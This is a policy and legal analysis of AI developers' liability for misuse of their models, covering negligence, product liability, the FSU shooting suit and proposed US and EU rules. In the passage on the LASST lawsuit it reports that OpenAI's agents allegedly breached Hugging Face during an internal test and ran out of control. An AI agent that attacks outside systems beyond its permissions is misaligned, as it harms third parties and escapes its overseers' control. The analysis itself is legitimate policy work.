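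The same reasoning applies to Tuesday's break-in code. Developers install safeguards against hacking because some users will try to hack, and leading developers publish reports about users who did. A leading developer would therefore find it hard to call the break-in unforeseeable. The answer would be different if the user had taken Monday's list of servers, driven to the building and set it on fire, because developers don't filter break-in code to prevent arson.

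However, judges have a good deal of freedom in how they apply foreseeability. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Some courts have also protected gun makers from liability for plainly foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or too hard to manage. States have disagreed about the liability of gun makers and may disagree about that of AI developers too.

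### The Hand test

Foreseeing a crime does not make a developer careless if preventing it would have cost too much. The best-known way to compare the two comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

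B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million and cut the chance of a $5 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The reduction is one percentage point, so the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $50 million (0.01 × $5 billion). Because the safeguard costs less than that, a developer that omits it looks careless.

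Now suppose the safeguard also blocks legitimate work worth $40 million, perhaps because security staff can no longer test their own networks. The full burden is then $60 million, which is more than $50 million, so omitting the safeguard is reasonable. Dual use matters in a negligence case because each false positive adds to the safeguard's burden.

The victim's lawyer can respond by proposing a better safeguard, such as vetting security professionals and letting them through. That system might cost $25 million and block only $10 million of legitimate work, for a total burden of $35 million. A developer that had neither safeguard would then look careless again.

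A small error in the estimates can also reverse the result. If the original safeguard cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points instead of one, it would prevent $75 million in expected losses, enough to justify even the $60 million burden. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare attack that precisely. Judges and juries therefore rarely do this calculation with real figures, but it shows which facts each side needs to prove.

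### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society.

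Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence, partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. The figures from the Hand example can illustrate the argument. Assume that the safeguard blocks $40 million of legitimate work, but that the developer loses only $5 million of this in fees and its customers lose the rest. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

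| Who pays | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 100 | 110 |
| The developer, under strict liability | 100 | 75 |
| The developer, under negligence | 0 | 25 |

Society is $10 million better off without the safeguard. Under strict liability, the developer would install it anyway, because it would save $50 million in expected damages and bear only $25 million of the burden. Under negligence, a court would also count the customers' losses and would not hold the developer liable for leaving the safeguard out.

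But the zero in the last row also shows a problem with negligence, because the victims still face $100 million in expected losses and nobody has to compensate them. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability combined with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of, and to consider whether to release a model at all. If the model's total benefits were worth only $80 million, releasing it would do more harm than good, but a court that examined the developer's safeguards one at a time might find nothing careless.

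A developer worth $10 billion has little more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion catastrophe than a $10 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. To deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become disasters. Developers would then bear the cost of the larger risk in advance.

Strict liability can also stop a worthwhile release. A developer facing $100 million in expected damages would not release a model that earned it only $60 million, even if the model brought users $500 million in benefits. Ramakrishnan's argument seems stronger for deliberate misuse of general-purpose models, where nearly all users are honest and keep most of the benefit. Weil's argument is stronger when the system goes wrong in a way that nobody knows how to prevent, because the victim cannot name a precaution that the developer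 missed.

Judges are unlikely to adopt strict liability soon. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, but they note that courts hesitate to add activities to that category. Courts also typically refuse to apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession. That would help a developer that publishes a model's weights more than one that runs the model on its own servers.

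### Is a chatbot a defective product?

Claims about a product's design mostly involve comparing costs and benefits, even though lawyers often call product liability strict. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether its risks outweigh its benefits, and many states require the plaintiff to describe a reasonable alternative design, a safer version that the maker could have sold at an acceptable cost.

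In the stolen-files case, the alternative might be the same agent with an added check that the user has permission to test a server before the agent attacks it. The company could point to developers that already vet security professionals to show that such a check is feasible. The developer would present evidence of the legitimate work that the check blocks. The law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against what fixing it would do to the product. That comparison is close to the Hand test, so the choice between a negligence claim and a design claim may matter less than it seems.

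The plaintiff must also show that the AI system is a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a leading summary of American law that defines products as tangible property distributed commercially. Courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. They have also protected ideas from product claims. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim from two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and become seriously ill, because the information in a book is not a product.

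*Garcia v. Character Technologies* weakened this obstacle in 2025. A 14-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot character, and his mother sued the company that ran the app. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. This distinction is difficult to apply to misuse, because a missing filter is a design feature but the harm comes from the words the filter would have stopped.

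The slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explain that this classification matters because a well-developed body of law applies to products. But *Garcia* was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the companies agreed to settle the case in January 2026. It also involved a user who harmed himself, so the judge did not have to decide whether another person's crime broke the chain of causation.

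The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, expressly classifies software and AI systems as products. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, considering its reasonably foreseeable use. If the maker refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective.

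Under the directive, a maker's liability is also not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage, so a user's crime would not excuse a developer whose product was defective. The company with the stolen files could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim. One of its employees could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but not for the loss of privacy alone. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the publisher of an open-weight model might have to show that it had no commercial purpose.

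### Aiding and abetting

A company that helps a criminal can be liable as an accomplice, a more serious accusation than carelessness. Two recent US Supreme Court decisions make that accusation difficult to prove against a business that serves the general public.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that the group used their services to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the aiding-and-abetting claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and the family had not shown a close link between the companies and this attack. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and a general failure to remove bad customers is not enough.

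In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government accused American gun companies of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico had to show that the companies had knowingly helped dealers break the law. The justices again ruled unanimously for the companies, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies had assisted, and indifference to what some dealers did was not enough to count as participating in their crimes.

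These rulings protect a developer that only knows that some of its users are criminals. They offer less protection once an employee has read Tuesday's conversation, understood it and left the account open. The developer could still argue that leaving it open was a failure to act, as in *Taamneh*. The hacked company could answer that Twitter only carried the group's messages, whereas the developer's system wrote the break-in code and then sorted the stolen files. No court has decided whether that difference matters. *Taamneh* also left room for liability when someone sells unusually dangerous goods to a known terrorist group, which could matter for a developer that gives a hacking model to a customer it has reason to distrust.

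Plaintiffs therefore usually prefer negligence. They need to prove only that the developer should have known and done better, not that it joined in.

### Section 230 and free speech

Two further defences could end a case before a court considers whether the developer was careless. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. So the victim of a lie on a social network usually has to sue the person who wrote it rather than the network.

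The defence applies only if someone else provided the information. The law defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. Unlike a social network, which displays what its users write, a chatbot composes its answers. A developer can reply that the model learned everything from text that other people wrote, but most human authors also learned from other people's writing. The defence looks stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, and very weak for Tuesday's break-in code, which the agent wrote itself.

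AI companies have also argued that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to accept this so early in the case. Even if the answers are speech, the protection has limits. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people using instructions from the book *Hit Man*. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding and abetting, because the publisher had admitted, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer would make no such admission, so the ruling does not show that courts would allow a claim based on carelessness alone.

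The free-speech defence is harder to use when an AI agent acts, for example by logging in to a stranger's server, than when it explains how computer intrusions work, as a book might. It is unclear how existing law applies when an AI system goes beyond producing answers and operates external systems itself, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), which relays reporting by the *New York Times*.

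### The Florida State University suit

A case in Florida raises almost all of these issues. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court. Her complaint in *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes claims for gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

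The complaint alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly identified guns from his photographs and explained how they worked, told him when the student union was busiest, and described how the country would react to a shooting at the university. The complaint says that any thinking person who saw all of this together would have recognised a plan, and that ChatGPT never sent the conversations to a human reviewer.

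The complaint lists several alternative designs: filters on requests and answers, software that judges a user's intent, automatic referral to human reviewers, and pausing a release when tests reveal a risk. It also argues that Section 230 does not apply because ChatGPT takes an active part in conversations and OpenAI helps create the answers.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). After the attack, the company identified an account it believed was Ikner's and gave information about it to the police (Observer Local News, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*). In court, OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to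 warn anyone.

Pusateri's point about public sources is mainly an argument about causation, and it is a good one for some of the answers. A student would probably know that the student union is busy at lunchtime. The complaint also says that ChatGPT had explained how to operate the shotgun, but that the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman then used a handgun. The allegation of encouragement is harder to rebut with this argument, because a search engine does not talk to its users as a friend would. But Joshi would have to prove that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and that this influenced his decision to attack. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT encouraged him.

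The claim about missing human review is weaker because some of the most alarming questions allegedly came on the day of the attack, when a reviewer might have had less than an hour to read them and reach the police. Joshi's case is stronger if the conversations of the preceding weeks already justified a review. Each of those might have looked harmless by itself, like the separate steps of a computer attack, so the court may have to decide whether reasonable care includes considering a user's conversations together over time.

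By October 2026 the parties were disputing whether the First Amendment shielded OpenAI's conduct. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi told the court it did not. No ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case had been reported by early December.

Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, also sued OpenAI in August, according to Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation and separately sued the company and Altman under the state's consumer-protection law. A federal judge sent that lawsuit back to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The attorney general has said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. But an accomplice normally has to intend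 to help the crime, as Krook explains for English law, and a program cannot have a guilty mind in the legal sense. To use that theory, prosecutors would need to show that a person at OpenAI had the intent, not just that the chatbot gave bad answers.

### When no user meant any harm

The law applies differently when there is no criminal user, as the lawsuit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an internal test. On 29 September, a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court. It accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system, or causes someone to access it, without permission.

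OpenAI cannot blame a user for its agents' breach of Hugging Face. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops it from arguing that the agents "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

LASST's main difficulty is the word "knowingly". If nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were attacking Hugging Face, LASST must persuade the court either that the agents' actions count as OpenAI's own or that the company knew enough about what they were doing. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue when Hugging Face was the victim, since the law on autonomous AI refers to harm "to the plaintiff". OpenAI calls the case "completely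 without merit".

LASST wants a court order to prevent further attacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order is easier to design here than in a misuse case because OpenAI chose the test, the agents and the computers they ran on. OpenAI would find it much harder to obey an order to stop millions of strangers from misusing ChatGPT.

A negligence claim by Hugging Face would not depend on who acted "knowingly", but Hugging Face would still have to identify what OpenAI did wrong in its own test. For this situation, Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that would let a victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime. Product liability would be a poor substitute because OpenAI was using the agents internally and had not sold them.

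According to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. As a competitor of OpenAI, Anthropic has a stake in how courts answer it.

### How safeguards become evidence

In all these cases, the developer's own safety work supplies much of the evidence. The same record can often help either side:

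| Evidence | How a victim could use it | How a developer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard it considered but omitted | It knew about an affordable precaution | Tests showed that the safeguard blocked too much honest work |
| A safeguard that other developers use | It fell below the industry's standard | It met or exceeded that standard |
| A test showing that the model can write break-in code | The misuse was foreseeable | It investigated the risk before release |
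| An alert on the user's account | It knew, or should have known, about this user | Such alerts are nearly always false |
| A published safety promise | It broke its own rule | It had a sensible policy and followed it |

Following the industry's standard is not always a complete defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable for losing two barges in a storm, even though few tugs carried reliable radios. He wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new devices. Similarly, a court could decide that every AI developer reviews alerts too slowly.

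Companies also set standards through their public statements. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence" (Claims Journal, 2026). A plaintiff can compare that statement with ChatGPT's actual answers. Failing to meet the standard does not prove negligence, since no safeguard works every time, but the statement makes it hard for the company to claim that it never considered the danger.

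An alert on an account becomes much stronger evidence of knowledge once a reviewer has read the conversation and written down a concern. The best evidence for the company whose files were stolen would be a note in which a reviewer wrote on Monday evening that the user seemed to be preparing an attack, followed by no action on Tuesday.

Under a US federal rule of evidence, a victim generally cannot use an improvement made after the harm to prove that the earlier design was careless. Without this rule, a developer might leave a broken safeguard unrepaired until the lawsuit was over. The victim can still use the improvement as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the developer denies this.

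No equivalent rule covers research done before the harm. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because a worrying test result may later be used as evidence in court. A company that never ran the test can say it did not know about the risk. Judges can limit this advantage by treating well-publicised kinds of misuse as foreseeable whether or not the developer tested for them, but this does not help with dangers that only the developer can discover.

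## Should the law act before release or after harm?

A victim can sue only after harm occurs, but legislators can also set rules that a developer must follow before releasing a model. Lawyers call such rules ex ante and call liability, which applies after harm, ex post.

### Four tests

To compare the two approaches, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four tests.

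Whether the law should act before release or after harm depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A company that faces liability can use what it knows about its own product to choose precautions, whereas a regulator has to find out what each precaution costs and how well it works. If the government knows more, for instance from secret intelligence, it may do better by setting a rule.

Another test is whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause. If it couldn't, it has too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes. The same problem arises if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they don't know who harmed them or have each lost very little.

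The last test is how much each legal approach costs to run. Courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors have to check careful companies as well as careless ones. But lawsuits are expensive. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases, with lawyers' fees and other expenses taking up the rest.

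Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for most ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), explains why neither liability nor regulation is enough alone. Regulators lack perfect information, and some wrongdoers escape lawsuits or can't pay, so using both is generally better.

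### A fraud, an intrusion and a mass killing

The tests give different results for different kinds of misuse. One user might have a chatbot write letters that cheat 10,000 people of $200 each. Another might have an agent break into a hospital group's network, costing the group $300 million. A third might get help with a biological weapon that kills 100,000 people, a loss of $1 trillion if the law values each death at $10 million.

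| Test | Fraud ($2 million) | Intrusion ($300 million) | Biological attack ($1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer about its accounts, the police about current scams | Mainly the developer | The developer about its model, the government about weapons |
| Can the developer pay? | Yes | A large one can | Almost certainly not |
| Will victims sue? | Hardly ever | Yes, if they learn that the attacker used AI | Many would, but the money would run out |
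| Which is cheaper to run? | Neither private lawsuits nor checks on every model | Lawsuits, if such attacks are rare | Checks on the few developers with capable models |

Liability works fairly well for the hospital group. Its losses are large enough to justify hiring lawyers, and the developer knows better than any regulator which safeguard would have stopped the attack. But the group will struggle to find out that the attacker used AI at all. Requiring developers to keep records and notify victims would therefore make liability more effective.

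The people who lost $200 will not sue, even if they have a strong case. Checking models before release would not help them much either, because a request for a polite letter from a bank looks ordinary, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block legitimate letters. A public authority is better placed to act because it can add up all 10,000 losses, prosecute the fraudster and fine a developer that knew about the account and did nothing.

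The case for the law acting before release is clearest for biological attacks. A court could not make the developer pay for the harm afterward, and payment would not undo it. The government may also have classified weapons information that the developer lacks.

These answers assume a large developer and a hosted model. A start-up worth $50 million could not pay for the intrusion either. With an open-weight model, there may be no records linking the attacker to the developer, so even the hospital group would struggle to sue. The case for rules that apply before release is therefore stronger for small developers of powerful models and for developers that publish weights, although they are also the least able to afford to comply with many rules.

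### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem of payment with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in harm. It can choose among three safety programmes. Adding the cost of each programme to the expected loss gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Total for a developer that always has to pay |
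|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer does best with the basic one because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. If the developer expected a court to recognise the difference between the programmes, a negligence rule would give it more reason to spend, since a careful developer might escape liability altogether. A regulator could require the comprehensive programme if it knew these figures, but it would have to get them largely from developers.

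Ramakrishnan also warns that after a first disaster, a company that already expects to go bankrupt may take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

Liability can also discourage companies from testing for risks, since a victim's lawyers can use the results against them. Proof that a company knew of the danger can add punitive damages to ordinary compensation.

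This can make ignorance profitable, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaw would create a 20% chance of a $200 million attack. The expected harm is $4 million (0.1 × 0.2 × $200 million). A test that would find the flaw costs $1 million and a repair costs $20 million, so testing, and repairing if necessary, costs $3 million on average ($1 million + 0.1 × $20 million), which is $1 million less for society than the expected harm.

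The developer may still lose money by testing. Suppose that victims win only a quarter of their cases against a developer that did not test, because they usually cannot prove that it should have known about the flaw. Its expected damages are then $1 million. Testing would lead it to spend $3 million, because it could not safely ignore the flaw once it had found it, so it can expect to save $2 million by not testing.

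Makers of other dangerous products have a similar incentive, but many also answer to a regulator that can demand tests. Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Some of the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, are still poorly understood.

Liability after harm can affect how a developer releases a model. The developer's logs may prove that an attacker used a hosted model, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model, the victim may never be able to show which model was involved. A developer that cares only about avoiding lawsuits therefore has a reason to release open weights, which make misuse harder to trace and stop. Under a negligence rule, however, it also has to consider that a court may find the release itself careless.

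Companies also have reasons to test. A good record can help prove reasonable care, and customers want a reliable product. Lawsuits can also bring out information. In the car industry, private plaintiffs' investigations have helped to start recalls. However, plaintiffs cannot obtain test results from a company if nobody did the testing.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and wants a law that requires developers to investigate and reduce their risks and empowers independent parties to check. This conclusion carries some weight because Ramakrishnan defends negligence law and thought in 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature. Ramakrishnan's reason then was that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but they are now emerging.

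### Can the law reward looking?

One reply is to punish wilful blindness, or avoiding knowledge to escape responsibility. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone if it had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable.

In the example, tripling the damages would raise the expected cost of not testing from $1 million to $3 million, the same as the cost of testing, so a slightly larger penalty would make testing worthwhile. But if most victims never learn which model the attacker used and only one case in twenty succeeds, expected damages fall to $200,000, and the penalty would have to exceed 15 times the loss. Because the penalty depends on a successful lawsuit, it deters least when harm is hard to trace. It also adds nothing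 when ordinary damages would already bankrupt the company. Personal liability helps more in a bankruptcy, because a director may still fear losing a house.

The law could also penalise missing evidence by letting courts assume that it would have counted against the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that any US state could adopt, would make developers keep test results, logs of model behaviour and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce the records for the relevant period, the court could make this assumption, known as an adverse inference. This would remove much of the benefit of deleting evidence or never creating it. However, keeping detailed logs for six years, instead of the 30 days under Anthropic's rule, would intrude much further on users' privacy. A legislature could reduce the intrusion by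 requiring long storage only for test results and flagged conversations.

Required testing is more direct. If every developer has to run the test, none can gain by avoiding it, and nobody has to wait for a victim to sue. But the regulator still has to know what to test for, and a company can run every required test without looking for other dangers. Independent testers are also hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of leading AI companies founded and largely staff many outside testing groups, and that these groups depend on the companies for access to models. A law could guarantee access, but it couldn't quickly produce experts with no ties to the industry.

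The last reply is to protect companies that look for problems and report them. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposes this. A developer that promptly reported a model's failure to a federal agency would get legal protection for the report, as companies do under a law on reporting cyberattacks. Investing in safeguards or warning others would not increase its liability.

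If the law only stops victims from using a company's report of a flaw in court, they can still prove their case with other evidence, and the government learns about the danger sooner. If reporting a flaw also removes liability for the harm it causes, a company can release a dangerous model, file a report and leave victims without compensation. The narrower protection seems clearly worthwhile. It works best together with required testing, since protecting reports does little when a company has nothing to report.

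### Who would pay?

Legislators also have to decide who pays when a user commits a crime with a developer's model. The main proposals differ widely:

| Proposal | Who pays | For what | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective frontier model | The model was not defective, or someone else had substantially altered it |
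| a16z's principles | Normally the user | Illegal acts with a general-purpose tool | For the developer, a presumption that the user is responsible |
| Ball's certification plan | The user, unless the developer was at least grossly negligent | Injury and loss of property through misuse | Certification by an approved private body |
| Florida's lawsuit | OpenAI and Sam Altman, if the state wins | Alleged breaches of consumer-protection law | No breach occurred |

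The Future of Life Institute's bill would settle the dispute over whether an AI model is a product, and would treat the developer as its manufacturer. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective. In deciding this, a court would consider whether the model's safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable jailbreaks and against fine-tuning that removes them.

The bill would be especially demanding for open-weight developers. A developer could escape responsibility by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. But this defence would fail if the developer should have known that the release would make the alteration possible. Since people routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models, the defence would rarely succeed in such cases.

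A victim could collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies, which could then seek a share from the others. The bill defines "deployer" broadly enough to include someone who uses a model for their own purposes, so a criminal user would also be liable, although usually unable to pay. A company pays only if its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The bill doesn't settle whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation, so a developer could still argue that it does.

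The venture capital firm a16z wants almost the reverse. The law would presume that a person who prompts a model to produce something illegal is responsible for it. A victim could overcome this presumption in some cases, such as when the developer intentionally designed the product to do wrong. Each defendant would pay only its own share of the damages, and legislators would consider capping them and barring claims filed too long after a product's release.

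The firm invests in AI companies, which would save money under these rules. It acknowledges this interest but argues that, because its funds last 10 to 20 years, it would also suffer if unsafe products turned the public against AI. That argument is fair for the industry as a whole but weaker for a single investment, which the firm may be able to sell before any harm appears.

The firm's main argument is that heavy liability would leave the market to a few very large companies, a concern Jeremy Howard shares, and that safeguards can make a product much less useful to honest people. But a negligence rule already lets a court consider that loss of usefulness, without a presumption against the victim. The firm also opposes most audits and assessments before release. With both liability and regulation reduced, little would restrain a careless developer whose users cannot be traced or cannot pay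 damages, and the proposal does not deal adequately with the biological attack.

Ball would also protect developers from lawsuits over misuse, but only if they met certain conditions, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. To qualify, a developer would choose one of these bodies and submit to yearly audits. It would lose its protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. If the commission closed a lax private body, every developer certified by that body would also lose protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient one.

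Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that making suppliers of such basic technologies liable for every misuse would mean making them pay for the misdeeds of a whole civilisation. But a model can write a fraudster's words, while a phone company only carries them, and negligence law would not hold a developer liable for every misuse anyway. The comparison works better as an argument for regulation, as Ball accepts, since many of the industries he cites are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

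The safe harbour would reduce developers' incentive to avoid testing their systems for dangers. A certified developer could test freely, because an ordinary mistake would no longer expose it to lawsuits over misuse. Developers would still have some incentive not to test for the worst dangers, since ignoring a serious result could amount to recklessness and end the protection.

The shield's main drawback is that victims of ordinary carelessness would get nothing from the developer. Ball suggests compromises, such as limiting the shield to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or replacing it with a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut. A compensation fund would be another compromise. Ball notes that the American programme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% of its money to victims, but he does not propose a similar fund for AI.

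Florida's attorney general is using existing law instead of waiting for a new one. After the university shooting, the state filed a consumer-protection lawsuit and opened a criminal investigation, neither of which depends on whether victims can afford to sue. Public enforcement could be especially useful against small frauds. Even a16z wants public authorities, rather than private plaintiffs, to bring cases about AI development. But an attorney general is a politician with limited staff and may choose a famous case over one involving 10,000 small losses.

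### What developers must already do before release

The European Union has the most developed rules that apply before harm occurs. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the serious risks it finds, and protect the model against theft. The voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to assess, among other things, whether a model could help with biological and similar weapons or with large cyberattacks, and to report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The developer does not need the office's approval first, but the office can fine it later. These duties address the biological attack and some intrusions, but they would do much less about a fraudster's letters.

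In the United States, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage severe risks. Publication makes it easier to hold a developer to its own rules but does not ensure the rules are good.

The US federal government's system for reviewing new frontier models is formally voluntary. An executive order set it up at the start of June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that developers could give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

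Within two weeks the government showed that it could compel developers as well as ask them. After the Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to find software flaws, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

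The withdrawal shows an advantage of regulation over liability. The government could act without waiting for anyone to suffer a loss, and it did so within days, while a lawsuit would have taken years. The withdrawal also shows the risk of acting without a clear standard. The export rules were not written to decide how well a model must resist misuse, so a developer could not have known in advance what would satisfy the government. Legitimate users lost the models for more than two weeks, and if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, the withdrawal did very little to hinder attackers. A published standard, with a quick way to appeal, would have let both sides test that claim.

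The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### From the September push to three federal bills

In September 2026, after a summer in which several companies' AI agents broke into outside systems, senators began to demand binding rules. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of these bills had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

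In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no federal override of stronger state laws. They did not ask for new rules on compensation. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the strictest liability bill, also signed the letter, so it evidently does not think liability is enough.

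Senator Adam Schiff had made a similar case three days earlier. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

By early December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim and colleagues explain. They would affect misuse in different ways:

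| Proposal | Who tests the models | What happens before release | How it could affect misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Outside testers could expose weak safeguards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval | The regulator could refuse a model that is too easy to misuse |
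| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government staff inside the company | The model must meet government standards | The standards could set a minimum strength for safeguards |

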